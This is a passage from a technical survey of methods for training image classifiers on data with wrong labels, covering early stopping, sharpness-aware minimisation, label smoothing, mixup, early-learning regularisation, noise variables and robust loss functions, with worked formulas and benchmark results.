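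The errors mainly changed the later layers, which hold most of the task-specific information, and left the early layers much as they were with clean labels. This suggests that freezing the early layers would lose little. But restricting which parameters can change did not help in the one direct test, which used LoRA, a method that trains a small set of added parameters instead of the whole model. At 40% noise, GPT-2 reached 73.9% with LoRA and 75.5% with full fine-tuning. The paper also cites an earlier study that found such methods generally more robust, so the question is open.

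### When pretrained features are not enough

A linear classifier cannot recover distinctions that the features lack. On raw CIFAR-10 pixels, it resisted noise well but was only 41% accurate with perfect labels. With features from a good general model, the shortfall on an unfamiliar domain is smaller but remains. On EuroSAT with clean labels, frozen DINOv2 features gave 94.4% accuracy, while the best network pretrained on the satellite images and then fine-tuned reached 97.6% and was still ahead at 40% noise. *Adaptation of Foundation Models for Medical Image Analysis* (2025) warns that good results from linear classifiers on tidy benchmarks may hide weaknesses in clinical use, where images are more varied.

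The pretrained weights that work best with clean labels are not always the best choice for noisy ones. *Resolution scaling governs DINOv3 transfer performance in chest radiograph classification* (2025) compares three sets of pretrained weights as starting points for detecting abnormalities in X-rays, scored by AUC on a scale of 0 to 100. With clean labels, the newer DINOv3 scored 90.3, DINOv2 89.0 and ImageNet weights 86.4. With 40% symmetric noise the order reversed, with ImageNet weights scoring about 81, DINOv2 about 80 and DINOv3 about 78.

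Better features also cannot correct errors that make the wrong label the most common one. When Zhu and colleagues injected instance-dependent noise into CIFAR-10, the linear classifier on DINOv2 features was 98.2% accurate at 30% noise, 93.4% at 40% and 74.7% at 50%, compared with 99.1% at 50% symmetric noise. Class-dependent errors cause the same problem for ambiguous inputs, such as blurred pictures of trucks. A small classifier then learns the wrong answer because it closely fits the overall pattern of the labels.

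A linear classifier on pretrained features can fail on imbalanced data even when the errors are symmetric. Li and Wang (2026), in *Beyond Small-Loss*, trained one on frozen DINOv2 features to recognise eight kinds of skin lesion, and measured balanced accuracy, the average of the accuracies on each class. It fell from 62.2% with clean labels to 47.2% at 20% symmetric noise and 40.9% at 40%. With 40% class-dependent noise it was 48.1%. The full data set has 12,875 images in the largest class and 239 in the smallest. If 40% of the images in each class are relabelled evenly among the other seven, about 740 images from the largest class end up in the smallest, which keeps only about 143 of its own.

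The guarantee for symmetric noise concerns plain accuracy, so it does not cover this case. Balanced accuracy gives each image of a rare class more weight, and Li and Wang weighted the training loss similarly. Weights calculated from the noisy labels are wrong because the noise makes the rare class look several times larger than it is. For an ambiguous image, this error can change the predicted class.

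## Keeping the network from memorising wrong labels

A developer who has no suitable pretrained features, or who needs to train the whole network, can instead limit how closely the network fits individual labels. The methods in this section keep every example and need no list of suspect labels. Most rely on networks fitting correct labels before wrong ones.

### Early stopping

The simplest defence is to stop training before the network fits the wrong labels. Li, Soltanolkotabi and Oymak (2019), in *Gradient Descent with Early Stopping is Provably Robust to Label Noise*, proved that this works under four assumptions:

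- The inputs form tight clusters of similar size, and all inputs in a cluster have the same true class.
- The classes are numbers between −1 and 1, and any two of them differ by at least δ.
- At most a share η of the labels in each cluster are wrong, and η is no larger than δ/8.
- The network has one hidden layer with a smooth activation function, and enough units for the number of clusters. Gradient descent on the squared error trains only the weights leading into that layer, starting from random values.

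After a limited number of steps, which typically grows no faster than the number of clusters, the network predicts the true class of every training example, including the mislabelled ones. It also correctly classifies any new input that falls inside a cluster.

The proof depends on how the predictions respond to the weights. Gradient descent shrinks each component of the training error by a factor of 1 − aσ² per step, where a is the step size and σ measures how strongly the weights affect that component. Inputs in one cluster are nearly alike, so changing the weights tends to move their predictions together. This makes σ large for changes shared by the whole cluster and small for changes that separate one example from its neighbours. If a is 0.5 and σ² is 1 for a shared change and 0.01 for a separating one, ten steps remove 99.9% of the shared error but only 5% of the separating error. The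 network therefore learns the correct labels quickly, because they are the same throughout a cluster, and takes far longer to fit a wrong label, which differs from its neighbours' labels.

Wrong labels still shift the average label of their cluster, and the network also learns this average quickly. Since labels differ by at most 2, the shift is at most 2η. If η ≤ δ/8, the shift is at most δ/4, so the average is still closest to the true class's label.

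To memorise wrong labels, the weights must also move far from their starting values. If two inputs are a distance d apart, the weights must move by at least about δ/d to make the two outputs differ by δ, so more similar inputs require a longer move. The distance the weights must move to learn the correct labels grows only with the square root of the number of clusters.

The guarantee covers much less noise than networks tolerate in practice. With two classes, δ can be as large as 2, which allows 25% wrong labels. With ten classes between −1 and 1, δ is at most 2/9, which allows less than 3%. But when Li, Soltanolkotabi and Oymak redrew half the MNIST labels at random and stopped training early, the network's predictions still matched the true labels of nearly all the training images. They also found some support for the cluster assumption in real photographs. For 10,000 CIFAR-10 images of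 aeroplanes and automobiles, only 10 to 20 values of σ exceeded a tenth of the largest.

Liu, Razavian and colleagues (2020), in *Early-Learning Regularization Prevents Memorization of Noisy Labels*, proved that even a linear classifier learns the true classes first and memorises the wrong labels later, if each input has nearly as many values as there are training examples. The gradient of cross-entropy on the class scores is p − y, where p is the vector of predicted probabilities and y has a 1 for the given label and 0 elsewhere. As the classifier learns the true classes, p − y shrinks for correctly labelled examples and grows for mislabelled ones, so the wrong labels eventually dominate the gradient even though they are a minority.

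Early stopping fails when most examples in a cluster share the same wrong label, as with the cats that look like dogs, because the network learns that label as quickly as a correct one. It also helps little when accuracy barely declines after its peak, as with the web errors on Stanford Cars. Even a clear peak is difficult to find without clean labels.

### Weight decay and dropout

Weight decay adds (λ/2)‖w‖² to the loss, where w stands for all the weights. Each step then becomes

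w ← (1 − aλ)w − a∇L

so every weight shrinks slightly unless the data keep pushing it up. If memorisation needs large changes to the weights, this should make it harder. Li, Soltanolkotabi and Oymak's theory suggests penalising the distance from the starting weights instead, ‖w − w₀‖².

Baek, Kolter and Raghunathan (2024) show in *Why is SAM Robust to Label Noise?* that, in a linear model with squared loss and labels +1 and −1, the direction of the weights approaches the sum of all inputs, each multiplied by its label, as the weight decay λ grows. Every example then counts equally, and random label flips at rate η scale the true signal by 1 − 2η without changing its direction.

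Weight decay is less dependable in a deep network, since several of the networks that Zhang and colleagues tested memorised random labels despite it. A penalty strong enough to prevent this may also stop the network from learning the real classes. Weight decay is still worth tuning, and it probably explains part of the high cross-entropy baseline of Lemire Paquin and colleagues.

During training, dropout sets each hidden unit's output h to zero with probability q and otherwise scales it to h/(1 − q), which keeps the average the same. If a network relies on a few units to recognise a mislabelled picture, dropout removes some of them on many passes, which slows memorisation. Arpit and colleagues found that well-tuned dropout could hinder memorisation of random labels without lowering accuracy on real data. Dropout also did slightly better than MentorMix on Stanford Cars with label errors from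 the web.

### Sharpness-aware minimisation

Sharpness-aware minimisation (SAM) looks for weights whose neighbours also have a low loss. It minimises the highest loss within a distance ρ of the current weights, using two gradient calculations per step. The first gives the direction in which the loss rises fastest, g = ∇L(w). The second gives the gradient at the shifted point, which the optimiser applies to the original weights:

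w ← w − a∇L(w + ρg/‖g‖)

In *Sharpness-Aware Minimization for Efficiently Improving Generalization* (2020), SAM reached 95.1%, 93.4%, 90.5% and 77.9% accuracy on CIFAR-10 at 20%, 40%, 60% and 80% label noise. Of the specialised methods at the time, only MentorMix did better. The gain depends on the network and the noise. *ASAM* (2021) reports that with a smaller network, SAM beat ordinary training by 4.1 percentage points at 60% noise but by only 1.6 at 80%. The radius ρ may need adjusting, since the original experiments halved it at 80% noise to keep training stable.

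The original motive was that flat regions of the loss generalise better. But Baek and colleagues point out that under label noise SAM's test accuracy peaks in the middle of training, so the flatness of the final solution cannot explain it. They studied a version that computes a separate shift for each example. In a linear model, this multiplies an example's gradient by

σ(−z + C)/σ(−z)

where σ is here the logistic function, z is the score in favour of the given label, and C is ρ times the length of the input. With C = 1, an example that the model already fits (z = 3) has its gradient multiplied by 2.5, while one that it gets badly wrong (z = −3) has its gradient multiplied by only 1.03. Correct labels therefore dominate the gradient for longer.

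Surprisingly, this is not what helps a deep network. The gradient is the product of the error p − y and a term for how the scores respond to the weights. Baek and colleagues applied SAM's shift to one of these at a time, on CIFAR-10 with 30% noise and no data augmentation:

| Training method | Best test accuracy |
|---|---|
| Ordinary gradient descent | 52.5 |
| SAM, shift applied to the error only | 54.1 |
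| SAM, shift applied to the response only | 69.2 |
| Full SAM | 69.5 |
| Ordinary, with a penalty on the last layer's inputs and weights | 60.8 |

For a two-layer linear network, shifting the response can be proved to be roughly equivalent to the penalty in the last row. That penalty recovers about half of SAM's gain and keeps the scores small. With K classes, if no two scores differ by more than C, the loss on any example is at least ln(1 + (K − 1)e^(−C)), so correctly labelled examples continue to contribute to the gradient. SAM therefore works partly like weight decay.

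A newer explanation concerns individual parameters. *Understanding SAM's Robustness to Noisy Labels through Gradient Down-weighting* (Luong, Nguyen and Tran, 2024) compared SAM's gradient with the ordinary one on CIFAR-10 at 50% noise. For 35% to 45% of the parameters, SAM's gradient had the same sign but was smaller. On those parameters, the ordinary gradient pointed in much the same direction as the gradient from the mislabelled examples alone. Restoring the ordinary gradient values for those parameters made the network memorise nearly 80% of the wrong labels, compared with about 30% under SAM.

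The experiment shows that these parameters matter, but the accompanying proof does not establish why. The proof covers a linear model, where SAM acts only through the error, and Baek and colleagues found that this effect gave almost no benefit in deep networks. The two groups used different versions of SAM and different settings, so their results may still be compatible.

Luong and colleagues used their finding to design SANER, which halves SAM's gradient on the same parameters. On CIFAR-100 with 50% symmetric noise, SAM beat ordinary training by 2.1 to 2.8 points on four networks, and SANER added another 2.1 to 6.7. These accuracies are from the best epoch, so the developer still has to choose when to stop training. On human labelling errors, SANER beat SAM by about two points. Neither method helped much on CIFAR-100 when 50% of the labels were wrong in a class-dependent way. SAM reached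 39.1%, about half its accuracy on clean labels, probably because one wrong label was as common as the correct one and the network had to guess between two classes.

### Label smoothing

Label smoothing replaces the one-hot label vector y with

(1 − r)y + r/K

where r is the smoothing rate. With three classes and r = 0.3, the label (1, 0, 0) becomes (0.8, 0.1, 0.1). The loss no longer falls as the network becomes more certain beyond 80%, so the network has less reason to fit each label with extreme confidence.

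Researchers disagree about whether label smoothing helps with wrong labels. According to *A Gift from Label Smoothing* (2022), Lukasik and colleagues argued in 2020 that smoothing corrects labels and shrinks the weights. *An Investigation of how Label Smoothing Affects Generalization* (2020) derives an optimal smoothing rate and reports experiments that support it under several kinds of label noise. Wei, Liu and colleagues replied in *To Smooth or Not?* (2021) that the benefit disappears at high noise, where the best rate can be negative. With a rate of r = −0.3, the label (1, 0, 0) becomes (1.2, −0.1, −0.1), which penalises the other classes directly.

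Their reasoning is that symmetric noise is already a form of smoothing. Averaged over many similar examples, noisy labels at rate η look like clean labels smoothed at rate Kη/(K − 1). If r* is the best rate for clean labels, the developer should add only enough smoothing to reach r* in total, or remove some if the noise has already gone past it:

r = ((K − 1)r* − Kη)/((K − 1) − Kη)

With ten classes and r* = 0.1, this is zero at 9% noise and −0.62 at 40%.

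The table shows test accuracy in percent under symmetric noise, with the best result from several positive and several negative rates.

| Smoothing | CIFAR-10, 20% | CIFAR-10, 40% | CIFAR-10, 60% | CIFAR-100, 40% | CIFAR-100, 60% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 85.1 | 80.4 | 75.3 | 48.0 | 38.1 |
| Positive | 88.9 | 82.1 | 74.2 | 54.3 | 41.6 |
| Negative | 88.9 | 84.5 | 77.4 | 58.4 | 46.5 |

Positive smoothing beat no smoothing in every column except CIFAR-10 at 60%, but negative smoothing matched or beat positive smoothing in all of them. Under 20% class-dependent noise on CIFAR-10, however, positive smoothing did better, with 90.5% accuracy against 89.7%. The formula is a poor guide to the size of the best rate because it assumes unlimited data, in which memorisation isn't a problem. The best rate on clean CIFAR-10 was −0.4, from which the formula gives about −1.5 at 40% noise, but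 accuracy was highest at −6, the most negative rate tested. Negative smoothing is also harder to train with. Wei, Liu and colleagues report the better of two results, one from training with it from the start and one from starting with a network first trained with cross-entropy.

Smoothing was a modest defence even in 2021. In a separate comparison by the same group, early-learning regularisation reached 91.3% accuracy on CIFAR-10 at 40% label noise, while positive label smoothing reached 83.8% and negative label smoothing reached 84.9%.

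### Mixup

Mixup, a method from 2017, trains the network on blends of two examples. For each pair, it draws a share ℓ between 0 and 1 from a symmetric Beta(α, α) distribution and computes

x̃ = ℓx₁ + (1 − ℓ)x₂ and ỹ = ℓy₁ + (1 − ℓ)y₂

Suppose a cat picture labelled "dog" makes up 70% of a blend with a picture of a truck. The target is 0.7 for "dog" and 0.3 for "truck". The other picture and the proportions change every time, so the network is rarely trained on the same input and target twice. To memorise the wrong label, it has to predict "dog" in proportion to the cat picture's share of each blend, which is harder than fitting one fixed input and target.

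In the comparison by Liu, Razavian and colleagues, mixup raised peak accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 86.8% to 95.6% at a nominal 20% symmetric noise, and from 62.9% to 71.6% at 80%. DivideMix reached 93.2% at 80% noise, so mixup alone is a weak defence against heavy noise. The best value of mixup's parameter α may also depend on the noise level. For the mixup baseline in the original SAM experiments, the researchers tried four values of α and kept the best score at each noise level.

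Mixup remains useful as an ingredient of other methods, including DivideMix and an extended form of early-learning regularisation.

### Early-learning regularisation

Early-learning regularisation (ELR) uses the network's earlier predictions to resist wrong labels later. For each training example, it stores a running average t of the predicted probabilities p, and updates it whenever the example comes up:

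t ← βt + (1 − β)p

The loss for an example is then cross-entropy plus

λ log(1 − ⟨p, t⟩)

where ⟨p, t⟩ is the inner product, the sum over classes of p times t. This term falls as the prediction and its average agree more strongly on one class. Its gradient on the score of class c is λg_c, with

g_c = p_c(⟨p, t⟩ − t_c)/(1 − ⟨p, t⟩)

The total gradient on the scores is therefore p − y + λg. For the class with the largest average, t_c is larger than ⟨p, t⟩, so g_c is negative and the λg term pushes that class's score up during gradient descent. For a class with a small average, g_c is positive and the term pushes the score down.

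Take a picture of a cat labelled "dog". The network currently gives cat, dog and fox the probabilities 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, and the running average is 0.8, 0.1 and 0.1. The inner product is 0.56 + 0.02 + 0.01 = 0.59. With λ = 3, the gradients are:

| Class | Cross-entropy, p − y | Added term, λg | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cat | 0.70 | −1.08 | −0.38 |
| Dog | −0.80 | 0.72 | −0.08 |
| Fox | 0.10 | 0.36 | 0.46 |

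Cross-entropy alone would lower the cat score and sharply raise the dog score. With the added term, the dog score rises only a tenth as much, and the cat score rises instead of falling.

The term also increases the influence of correct labels. Suppose another cat has the right label, probabilities of 0.98, 0.01 and 0.01, and an average of 0.95, 0.03 and 0.02. The cross-entropy gradient on its cat score is −0.02, and adding the term with λ = 3 makes it −0.81. Correctly labelled examples therefore keep influencing the weights after the network has learned them.

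A more obvious penalty, the cross-entropy between t and p, has gradient λ(p − t). The running average t lags behind the prediction p, so this gradient lowers the probability of the true class just as the network becomes confident of it. When Liu, Razavian and colleagues tried this penalty, the network eventually memorised the wrong labels, although a larger λ delayed this. Averaging the target also matters, since accuracy on CIFAR-10 at 60% noise fell to 38% when they used the current prediction instead.

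ELR fails when the early predictions are wrong. If the picture in the example were really a dog, the ELR term would cancel nine tenths of the pull of a correct label. This can happen with hard but correctly labelled examples. When label errors follow a consistent pattern, the network can learn them early, and the term then protects them.

The best settings also depend on the dataset and the type of noise. Liu, Razavian and colleagues used β = 0.7 and λ = 3 for symmetric noise on CIFAR-10, β = 0.9 and λ = 1 for class-dependent noise, and β = 0.9 and λ = 7 for CIFAR-100. Small changes to these values made little difference, but a developer who doesn't know the type of noise has to tune β and λ.

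### A noise variable for each example

Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2022), in *Robust Training under Label Noise by Over-parameterization*, give every training example its own variables to absorb a wrong label. The network's prediction f(x) no longer has to match the label y by itself. Instead, training fits f(x) + s to y, where

s = u² · y − v² · (1 − y)

and u and v are vectors with one entry per class, multiplied entry by entry and limited to values between −1 and 1. For the cat labelled "dog", y is (0, 1, 0). If u is 1 for "dog" and v is 1 for "cat" and 0 for "fox", then s is (−1, 1, 0). The network can predict (1, 0, 0), the correct answer, and the sum still equals the wrong label. They call the method sparse over-parameterisation (SOP).

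The loss can reach zero with s = 0 and a network that has memorised every label, but the variables' starting values and the squares prevent this. The variables start at around one hundred-millionth, and the gradient of u² is proportional to u, so each step changes a variable by a percentage of its current value. If a variable grows by 20% per epoch while the network's prediction differs from the label, it is still practically zero when the mismatch lasts ten epochs, but reaches about 0.8 when it lasts 100. Correct labels are easy to fit, so their variables stay near zero, while the variables of wrong labels grow and account for the error. For a simplified linear model, Liu, Zhu and colleagues proved that this method recovers the true parameters if errors are rare enough and the data have a simple structure.

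The table shows test accuracy in percent under symmetric noise. The ELR rows come from the 2020 paper, and the second gives results for training with a learning rate that falls and resets every ten epochs.

| Method | CIFAR-10, 20% | 40% | 60% | 80% | CIFAR-100, 40% | 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy (2020 paper) | 87.0 | 81.9 | 74.1 | 53.8 | 48.2 | 18.1 |
| ELR | 91.2 | 89.2 | 86.1 | 73.9 | 68.3 | 29.8 |
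| ELR, resetting learning rate | 92.1 | 91.4 | 88.9 | 80.7 | 68.4 | 30.3 |
| SOP | 93.2 | 90.1 | 86.8 | 68.3 | 70.1 | 30.2 |

SOP beat the standard form of ELR except on CIFAR-10 at 80% noise, where it was 5.6 points behind. SOP assumes that errors are rare, which fits worst at that noise level. The comparison at 80% may also be uneven, because the two papers describe their symmetric noise differently. The learning rate schedule mattered as much as the choice of method, since ELR with learning rate resets overtook SOP on CIFAR-10 at 40% noise and above. On Clothing1M, which has real label errors, plain cross-entropy reached 69.1% accuracy, ELR 72.9% and SOP 73.5%, all starting from ImageNet weights.

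ELR and SOP both have extended versions that are more accurate. ELR+ adds mixup, a second network and an average of the weights over time. At 80% noise on CIFAR-10, mixup alone raised a single ELR network's accuracy from 72.5% to 81.4%, but at 40% noise it added only 0.2 points. The full ELR+ was roughly as accurate as DivideMix and trained in 2.3 hours, compared with 5.4 for DivideMix. SOP+ adds penalties for inconsistent predictions and unbalanced classes, and reached 94.0% accuracy at 80% noise.

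Neither ELR nor SOP held a top-three place on the CIFAR-10N or CIFAR-100N leaderboard in 2024. In *Combating Noisy Labels through Fostering Self- and Neighbor-Consistency*, Sun, Yao and colleagues (2026) attribute the two methods' weaker results to a risk of learning too little from the data. They have an interest in the comparison because their own method, which selects examples, is a competitor. But the criticism fits ELR, whose regularisation term cancels the effect of labels the network disagrees with, and so also slows learning from correct labels on difficult examples.

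## Loss functions that tolerate wrong labels

Cross-entropy gives the most weight to the labels that fit the network's predictions worst. Another defence keeps every training example and changes only the loss function, using one that gives those labels less weight.

### Symmetric losses

L(f(x), y) is the loss when classifier f receives input x and the label is y. The risk R(f) is the average loss over all possible inputs and their true labels, and the noisy risk R_η(f) is the same average with noisy labels. A loss is noise-tolerant if the classifier that minimises R_η is as accurate on clean data as the classifier that minimises R. This always holds when both risks have the same minimiser.

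Ghosh, Kumar and Sastry (2017), in *Robust Loss Functions under Label Noise for Deep Neural Networks*, proved that symmetric losses have this property under symmetric noise. A loss is symmetric if its sum over all K possible labels is a constant C, whatever the input and the classifier:

L(f(x), 1) + L(f(x), 2) + … + L(f(x), K) = C

Under symmetric noise, the expected loss for an example with true label y is (1 − η) L(f(x), y) plus η/(K − 1) times the sum of the losses for the wrong labels. Since the loss is symmetric, that sum equals C − L(f(x), y). Substituting this and averaging over all examples gives

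R_η(f) = (1 − ηK/(K − 1)) R(f) + Cη/(K − 1)

The last term is the same for every classifier, and the factor multiplying R(f) is positive when η is below (K − 1)/K. Below this noise rate, the classifier with the lowest risk on clean labels therefore also has the lowest risk on noisy labels. The result holds for any data distribution and any set of classifiers.

Mean absolute error (MAE) is the sum of the absolute differences between the predicted probabilities and the one-hot label. It equals 2 − 2p_y, where p_y is the predicted probability of the label. Summed over all K labels, it is 2K − 2 for any prediction, so MAE is symmetric. The sum for cross-entropy is −Σ ln p_k, which depends on the prediction. With three classes, it is 3.3 for an even prediction and 9.2 for probabilities of 0.98, 0.01 and 0.01. Noise therefore penalises confident predictions under cross-entropy. A flexible enough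 model with unlimited data would still rank the true class first under cross-entropy, but the guarantee for MAE also covers models too limited to match the label probabilities.

Tolerating class-dependent noise requires more conditions. The correct label must be the most common one for every class, the loss must lie between 0 and C/(K − 1), and some classifier must have zero clean risk. Ghosh and colleagues write the noisy risk as a constant minus a weighted sum of the losses for the wrong classes, where wrong class i has weight T_yy − T_yi. The first condition makes these weights positive, so the noisy risk is lowest when every wrong class has the highest loss allowed, as it does for a perfect classifier. MAE meets the condition on the loss, but ambiguous inputs such as the blurred truck rule out zero clean risk.

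The same zero-risk condition applies when the noise rate varies between examples and the errors spread evenly over the wrong classes. If the lowest clean risk is ρ instead of zero, training on the noisy labels gives a clean risk of at most ρ/(1 − Kη_max/(K − 1)), where η_max is the highest noise rate of any example. With ten classes (K = 10), this limit is 1.8ρ when η_max is 40% and 9ρ when it is 80%.

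### Why mean absolute error trains badly

Ghosh and colleagues trained a network on MNIST with 60% of the labels wrong. It reached 98.0% accuracy with MAE and 58.9% with cross-entropy. MAE does much worse on tasks with many classes, even when all the labels are correct. In *Generalized Cross Entropy Loss for Training Deep Neural Networks with Noisy Labels* (2018), Zhang and Sabuncu trained a network with MAE on clean CIFAR-100 labels for 2,000 epochs, and its test accuracy never exceeded 38.3%. With cross-entropy, it reached 39.9% after seven epochs.

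The difference comes from the gradients. Without its factor of 2, MAE is 1 − p_y, and its gradient is −∇p_y. The gradient of cross-entropy is −∇p_y/p_y. At the start of training with 100 classes, the network gives each label a probability of about 0.01, so the cross-entropy gradient is about 100 times as large. With respect to the score of the labelled class, the cross-entropy gradient has a size of 0.99 and the MAE gradient has a size of 0.0099.

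Late in training, the labels to which the network assigns a probability of 0.01 are mostly wrong. Cross-entropy gives these labels the most weight, while MAE gives them almost none. At the start of training, MAE also gives correct labels almost no weight, because the untrained network assigns them low probabilities too. Raising the learning rate a hundredfold would compensate at first, but the steps would probably become too large later, since MAE's gradient grows 25-fold as a label's probability rises from 0.01 to 0.5.

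### Losses as weightings of examples

In *A Curriculum View of Robust Loss Functions*, Ou and Zhang (2023) showed that many robust losses differ only in how much weight they give each example. They defined a margin Δ, the score of the labelled class minus the logarithm of the sum of exp(z_k) over the other classes, where z_k is the score of class k. The label's probability p_y is 1/(1 + exp(−Δ)), so training with any loss that depends only on p_y pushes the scores in the direction that raises Δ, and the choice of loss determines only the size of the push.

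The table shows these weights for four losses. The numbers for the last two losses, which the next subsection explains, assume q = 0.7 and an equal mixture.

| Loss | Formula | Weight | p_y = 0.01 | p_y = 0.5 | p_y = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | −ln p_y | 1 − p_y | 0.99 | 0.50 | 0.10 |
| MAE | 1 − p_y | p_y(1 − p_y) | 0.01 | 0.25 | 0.09 |
| Generalised cross-entropy | (1 − p_y^q)/q | p_y^q(1 − p_y) | 0.04 | 0.31 | 0.09 |
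| Symmetric cross-entropy | average of cross-entropy and MAE | (1 + p_y)(1 − p_y)/2 | 0.50 | 0.38 | 0.10 |

With MAE and generalised cross-entropy, an example's weight in training rises and then falls as the network gives its label a higher probability, so training concentrates on partly learned examples. Networks fit correct labels first, so correctly labelled examples gain weight sooner, while many mislabelled ones stay at low probabilities and have little effect.

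Ou and Zhang used this account to fix MAE. At the start of training, the average margin is about −2.6 with ten classes and −5.1 with 100, where MAE's weight is close to zero. They rescaled the margin inside the weight formula so that the starting weight doesn't depend on the number of classes. On clean CIFAR-100, this change raised MAE's accuracy from 3.7% to 71.0%, about the same as cross-entropy. With 40% symmetric noise, accuracy rose from 1.3% to 60.6%.

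### Compromises between cross-entropy and MAE

Generalised cross-entropy, (1 − p_y^q)/q, approaches cross-entropy as q approaches 0 and equals MAE at q = 1. Zhang and Sabuncu recommend q = 0.7. The loss isn't symmetric, but its sum over the K labels lies between (K − K^(1−q))/q and (K − 1)/q. With ten classes and q = 0.7, these bounds are 11.4 and 12.9.

Because the sum varies so little, training on noisy labels can raise the clean risk only a limited amount above its lowest possible value. With these settings, the increase is at most 0.11 at 40% noise and 1.14 at 80% noise. A classifier that gives every class the same probability has a loss of 1.14, so the guarantee at 80% noise is nearly useless.

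In the 2018 experiments, generalised cross-entropy reached 61.8% accuracy on CIFAR-100 at a nominal 40% symmetric noise, compared with 48.2% for cross-entropy and 9.0% for MAE. With 40% class-dependent flips on CIFAR-10, it reached only 76.7%, compared with 80.1% for cross-entropy. Zhang and Sabuncu think the network became confident in wrong labels because the flips were between similar classes. A truncated version raised accuracy to 82.3%. It makes the loss constant when the predicted probability of the given label is below 0.5, which removes those examples from training.

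Symmetric cross-entropy is a weighted sum of cross-entropy and reverse cross-entropy. Despite its name, it is not a symmetric loss. Reverse cross-entropy swaps the roles of label and prediction, giving −Σ p_k ln y_k, with a fixed negative number A in place of ln 0. Only the classes other than the label contribute, so the sum is −A(1 − p_y), a multiple of MAE. The cross-entropy part keeps training fast, but labels that the model gives low probability still have much of their influence, as the table shows.

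LogitClip keeps cross-entropy but limits the scores, or logits. If the score vector z is longer than a threshold τ, the method shortens it to τz/‖z‖ before the softmax. Two scores can then differ by at most √2·τ, so with K classes the loss on any label is at most ln(1 + (K − 1)exp(√2·τ)). As with SAM, smaller scores also keep correct labels contributing to the gradient.

### Normalised and asymmetric losses

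Dividing a positive loss by its sum over all K labels produces a symmetric loss, because the K normalised losses add up to 1. Normalised cross-entropy is ln p_y / Σ ln p_k. Like MAE, it underfits on CIFAR-100. Ou and Zhang report that training with it on clean labels gave only 31.6% accuracy on the training images and 29.7% on the test images. As the network becomes confident, the denominator grows, from 3.3 to 9.2 in the three-class example above, so the gradient shrinks much sooner than under plain cross-entropy.

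Active-passive losses add two symmetric losses, so the sum is also symmetric. The active loss, such as normalised cross-entropy, only raises the probability of the label, while the passive loss, such as MAE, also lowers the probabilities of the other classes. On clean CIFAR-100, the combination reached 68.3% accuracy, compared with 9.9% for MAE alone.

Ou and Zhang doubt the usual explanation for this gain, because MAE counts as active when written as 1 − p_y and as passive when written as a sum over classes. They attribute the gain to timing, since normalised cross-entropy gives large weights at the start that soon shrink, while MAE gives small weights that peak later. Two newer variants change the passive part. The active negative loss (2023) uses a normalised negative cross-entropy, and the joint asymmetric loss (2025) uses a modified squared error.

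Zhou, Liu and colleagues weakened the symmetry condition in *Asymmetric Loss Functions for Learning with Noisy Labels* (2021). Suppose an input receives the labels 1 to K with probabilities w_1 to w_K, and one of these is larger than the others. A loss is asymmetric for these probabilities if its average is lowest when the network gives the most common label a probability of 1. MAE has this property, but average cross-entropy is lowest when the predictions equal w_1 to w_K. If the correct label is the most common one for every input and the network is flexible enough, minimising an asymmetric loss gives the true classes, whatever the noise rates.

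Zhou and colleagues measure how asymmetric a loss is by a ratio r. They consider moving some probability from one class to another, divide the loss this saves on the second class by the loss it adds on the first, and take the smallest value over all such moves. The loss is asymmetric if the correct label is at least 1/r times as common as any wrong one. The ratio is 1 for MAE and 0 for generalised cross-entropy with q below 1, because that loss becomes infinitely steep as p_y approaches zero. Three new losses avoid this:

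- Asymmetric generalised cross-entropy is ((a + 1)^q − (a + p_y)^q)/q, with a above 0.
- The asymmetric unhinged loss is ((a − p_y)^s − (a − 1)^s)/s, with a above 1 and s above 0.
- The asymmetric exponential loss is exp(−p_y/a), with a above 0.

For the first loss with q below 1, r = (a/(a + 1))^(1−q). At 80% symmetric noise on ten classes, the correct label is 2.25 times as common as each wrong one, so with q = 0.5 the condition holds when a is at least 0.25. In the experiment, however, the network still memorised wrong labels at a = 0.3 and became robust only at larger values, which also made it fit the data less well.

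Used alone, the three losses reached 56% to 61% accuracy on CIFAR-10 with 40% class-dependent flips, while cross-entropy reached 74.7%. Adding normalised cross-entropy raised their accuracy to between 77% and 80%. *Variation-Bounded Loss for Noise-Tolerant Learning* (2025) relaxes the symmetry condition in another way, using the variation ratio. A smaller ratio brings a loss closer to symmetry and makes it more robust.

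### Losses proposed in 2025 and 2026

ANTIDOTE, the loss of Birrell and Ebrahimi, gives some examples less weight during training if this lowers the average loss, up to a limit. In its main version, an example's weight is proportional to exp(−loss/λ), and the weights in each batch average 1. With cross-entropy, exp(−loss/λ) equals p_y^(1/λ), the factor that generalised cross-entropy applies with q = 1/λ. Making the weights average 1 avoids the slow start, because each example still gets a weight of 1 when the model gives every label in a batch a probability of 0.01. The method adjusts λ during training to stay within the limit. A developer who wants training to ignore at most a share r of the examples can start with a limit of ln(1/(1 − r)), which is 0.51 for r = 40%.

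Lemire Paquin and colleagues make any loss symmetric by subtracting its average over the labels:

L(z, y) − (1/K) Σ L(z, k)

For cross-entropy this leaves −z_y plus the average score, which they call the multi-class unhinged loss. They proved that, apart from constants and trivial cases, this is the only convex symmetric loss that treats all classes alike and never increases as the label's score rises. In a symmetric loss, the loss for one label equals a constant minus the sum of the losses for the others, so if all of them are convex, each is also concave and must be linear.

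A linear loss has a constant gradient, so correct labels keep their full influence after the network has learned them, while MAE works by reducing the influence of unlikely labels. The unhinged loss has no lower limit, so the researchers scale the score vector to a fixed length. Their α-MAE combines both approaches:

(1 − α)(−z_y + average score) + αK(1 − p_y)

With 100 classes, the factor K raises the initial gradient of the MAE part from 0.0099 to 0.99. On clean CIFAR-100, α-MAE reached 74.0% accuracy, compared with 16.7% for MAE and 77.3% for cross-entropy.

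Hu and Ma (2026), in *Robust Losses from Univariate Base Functions for Noisy-Label Learning*, build losses from functions of a single variable in two ways. The first, target separation, takes a decreasing function h and computes

h(p_y) − a Σ h(p_k), summing over the classes k other than y

With a = 1/(K − 1), this loss is symmetric and equals, up to a constant factor, the loss that Lemire Paquin and colleagues would derive from h. The second reduction, the binary one, compares the label with one other class at a time. It applies a function g to p_y/(p_y + p_k) and averages over the other classes. The resulting loss is symmetric exactly when g(x) + g(1 − x) = 0.

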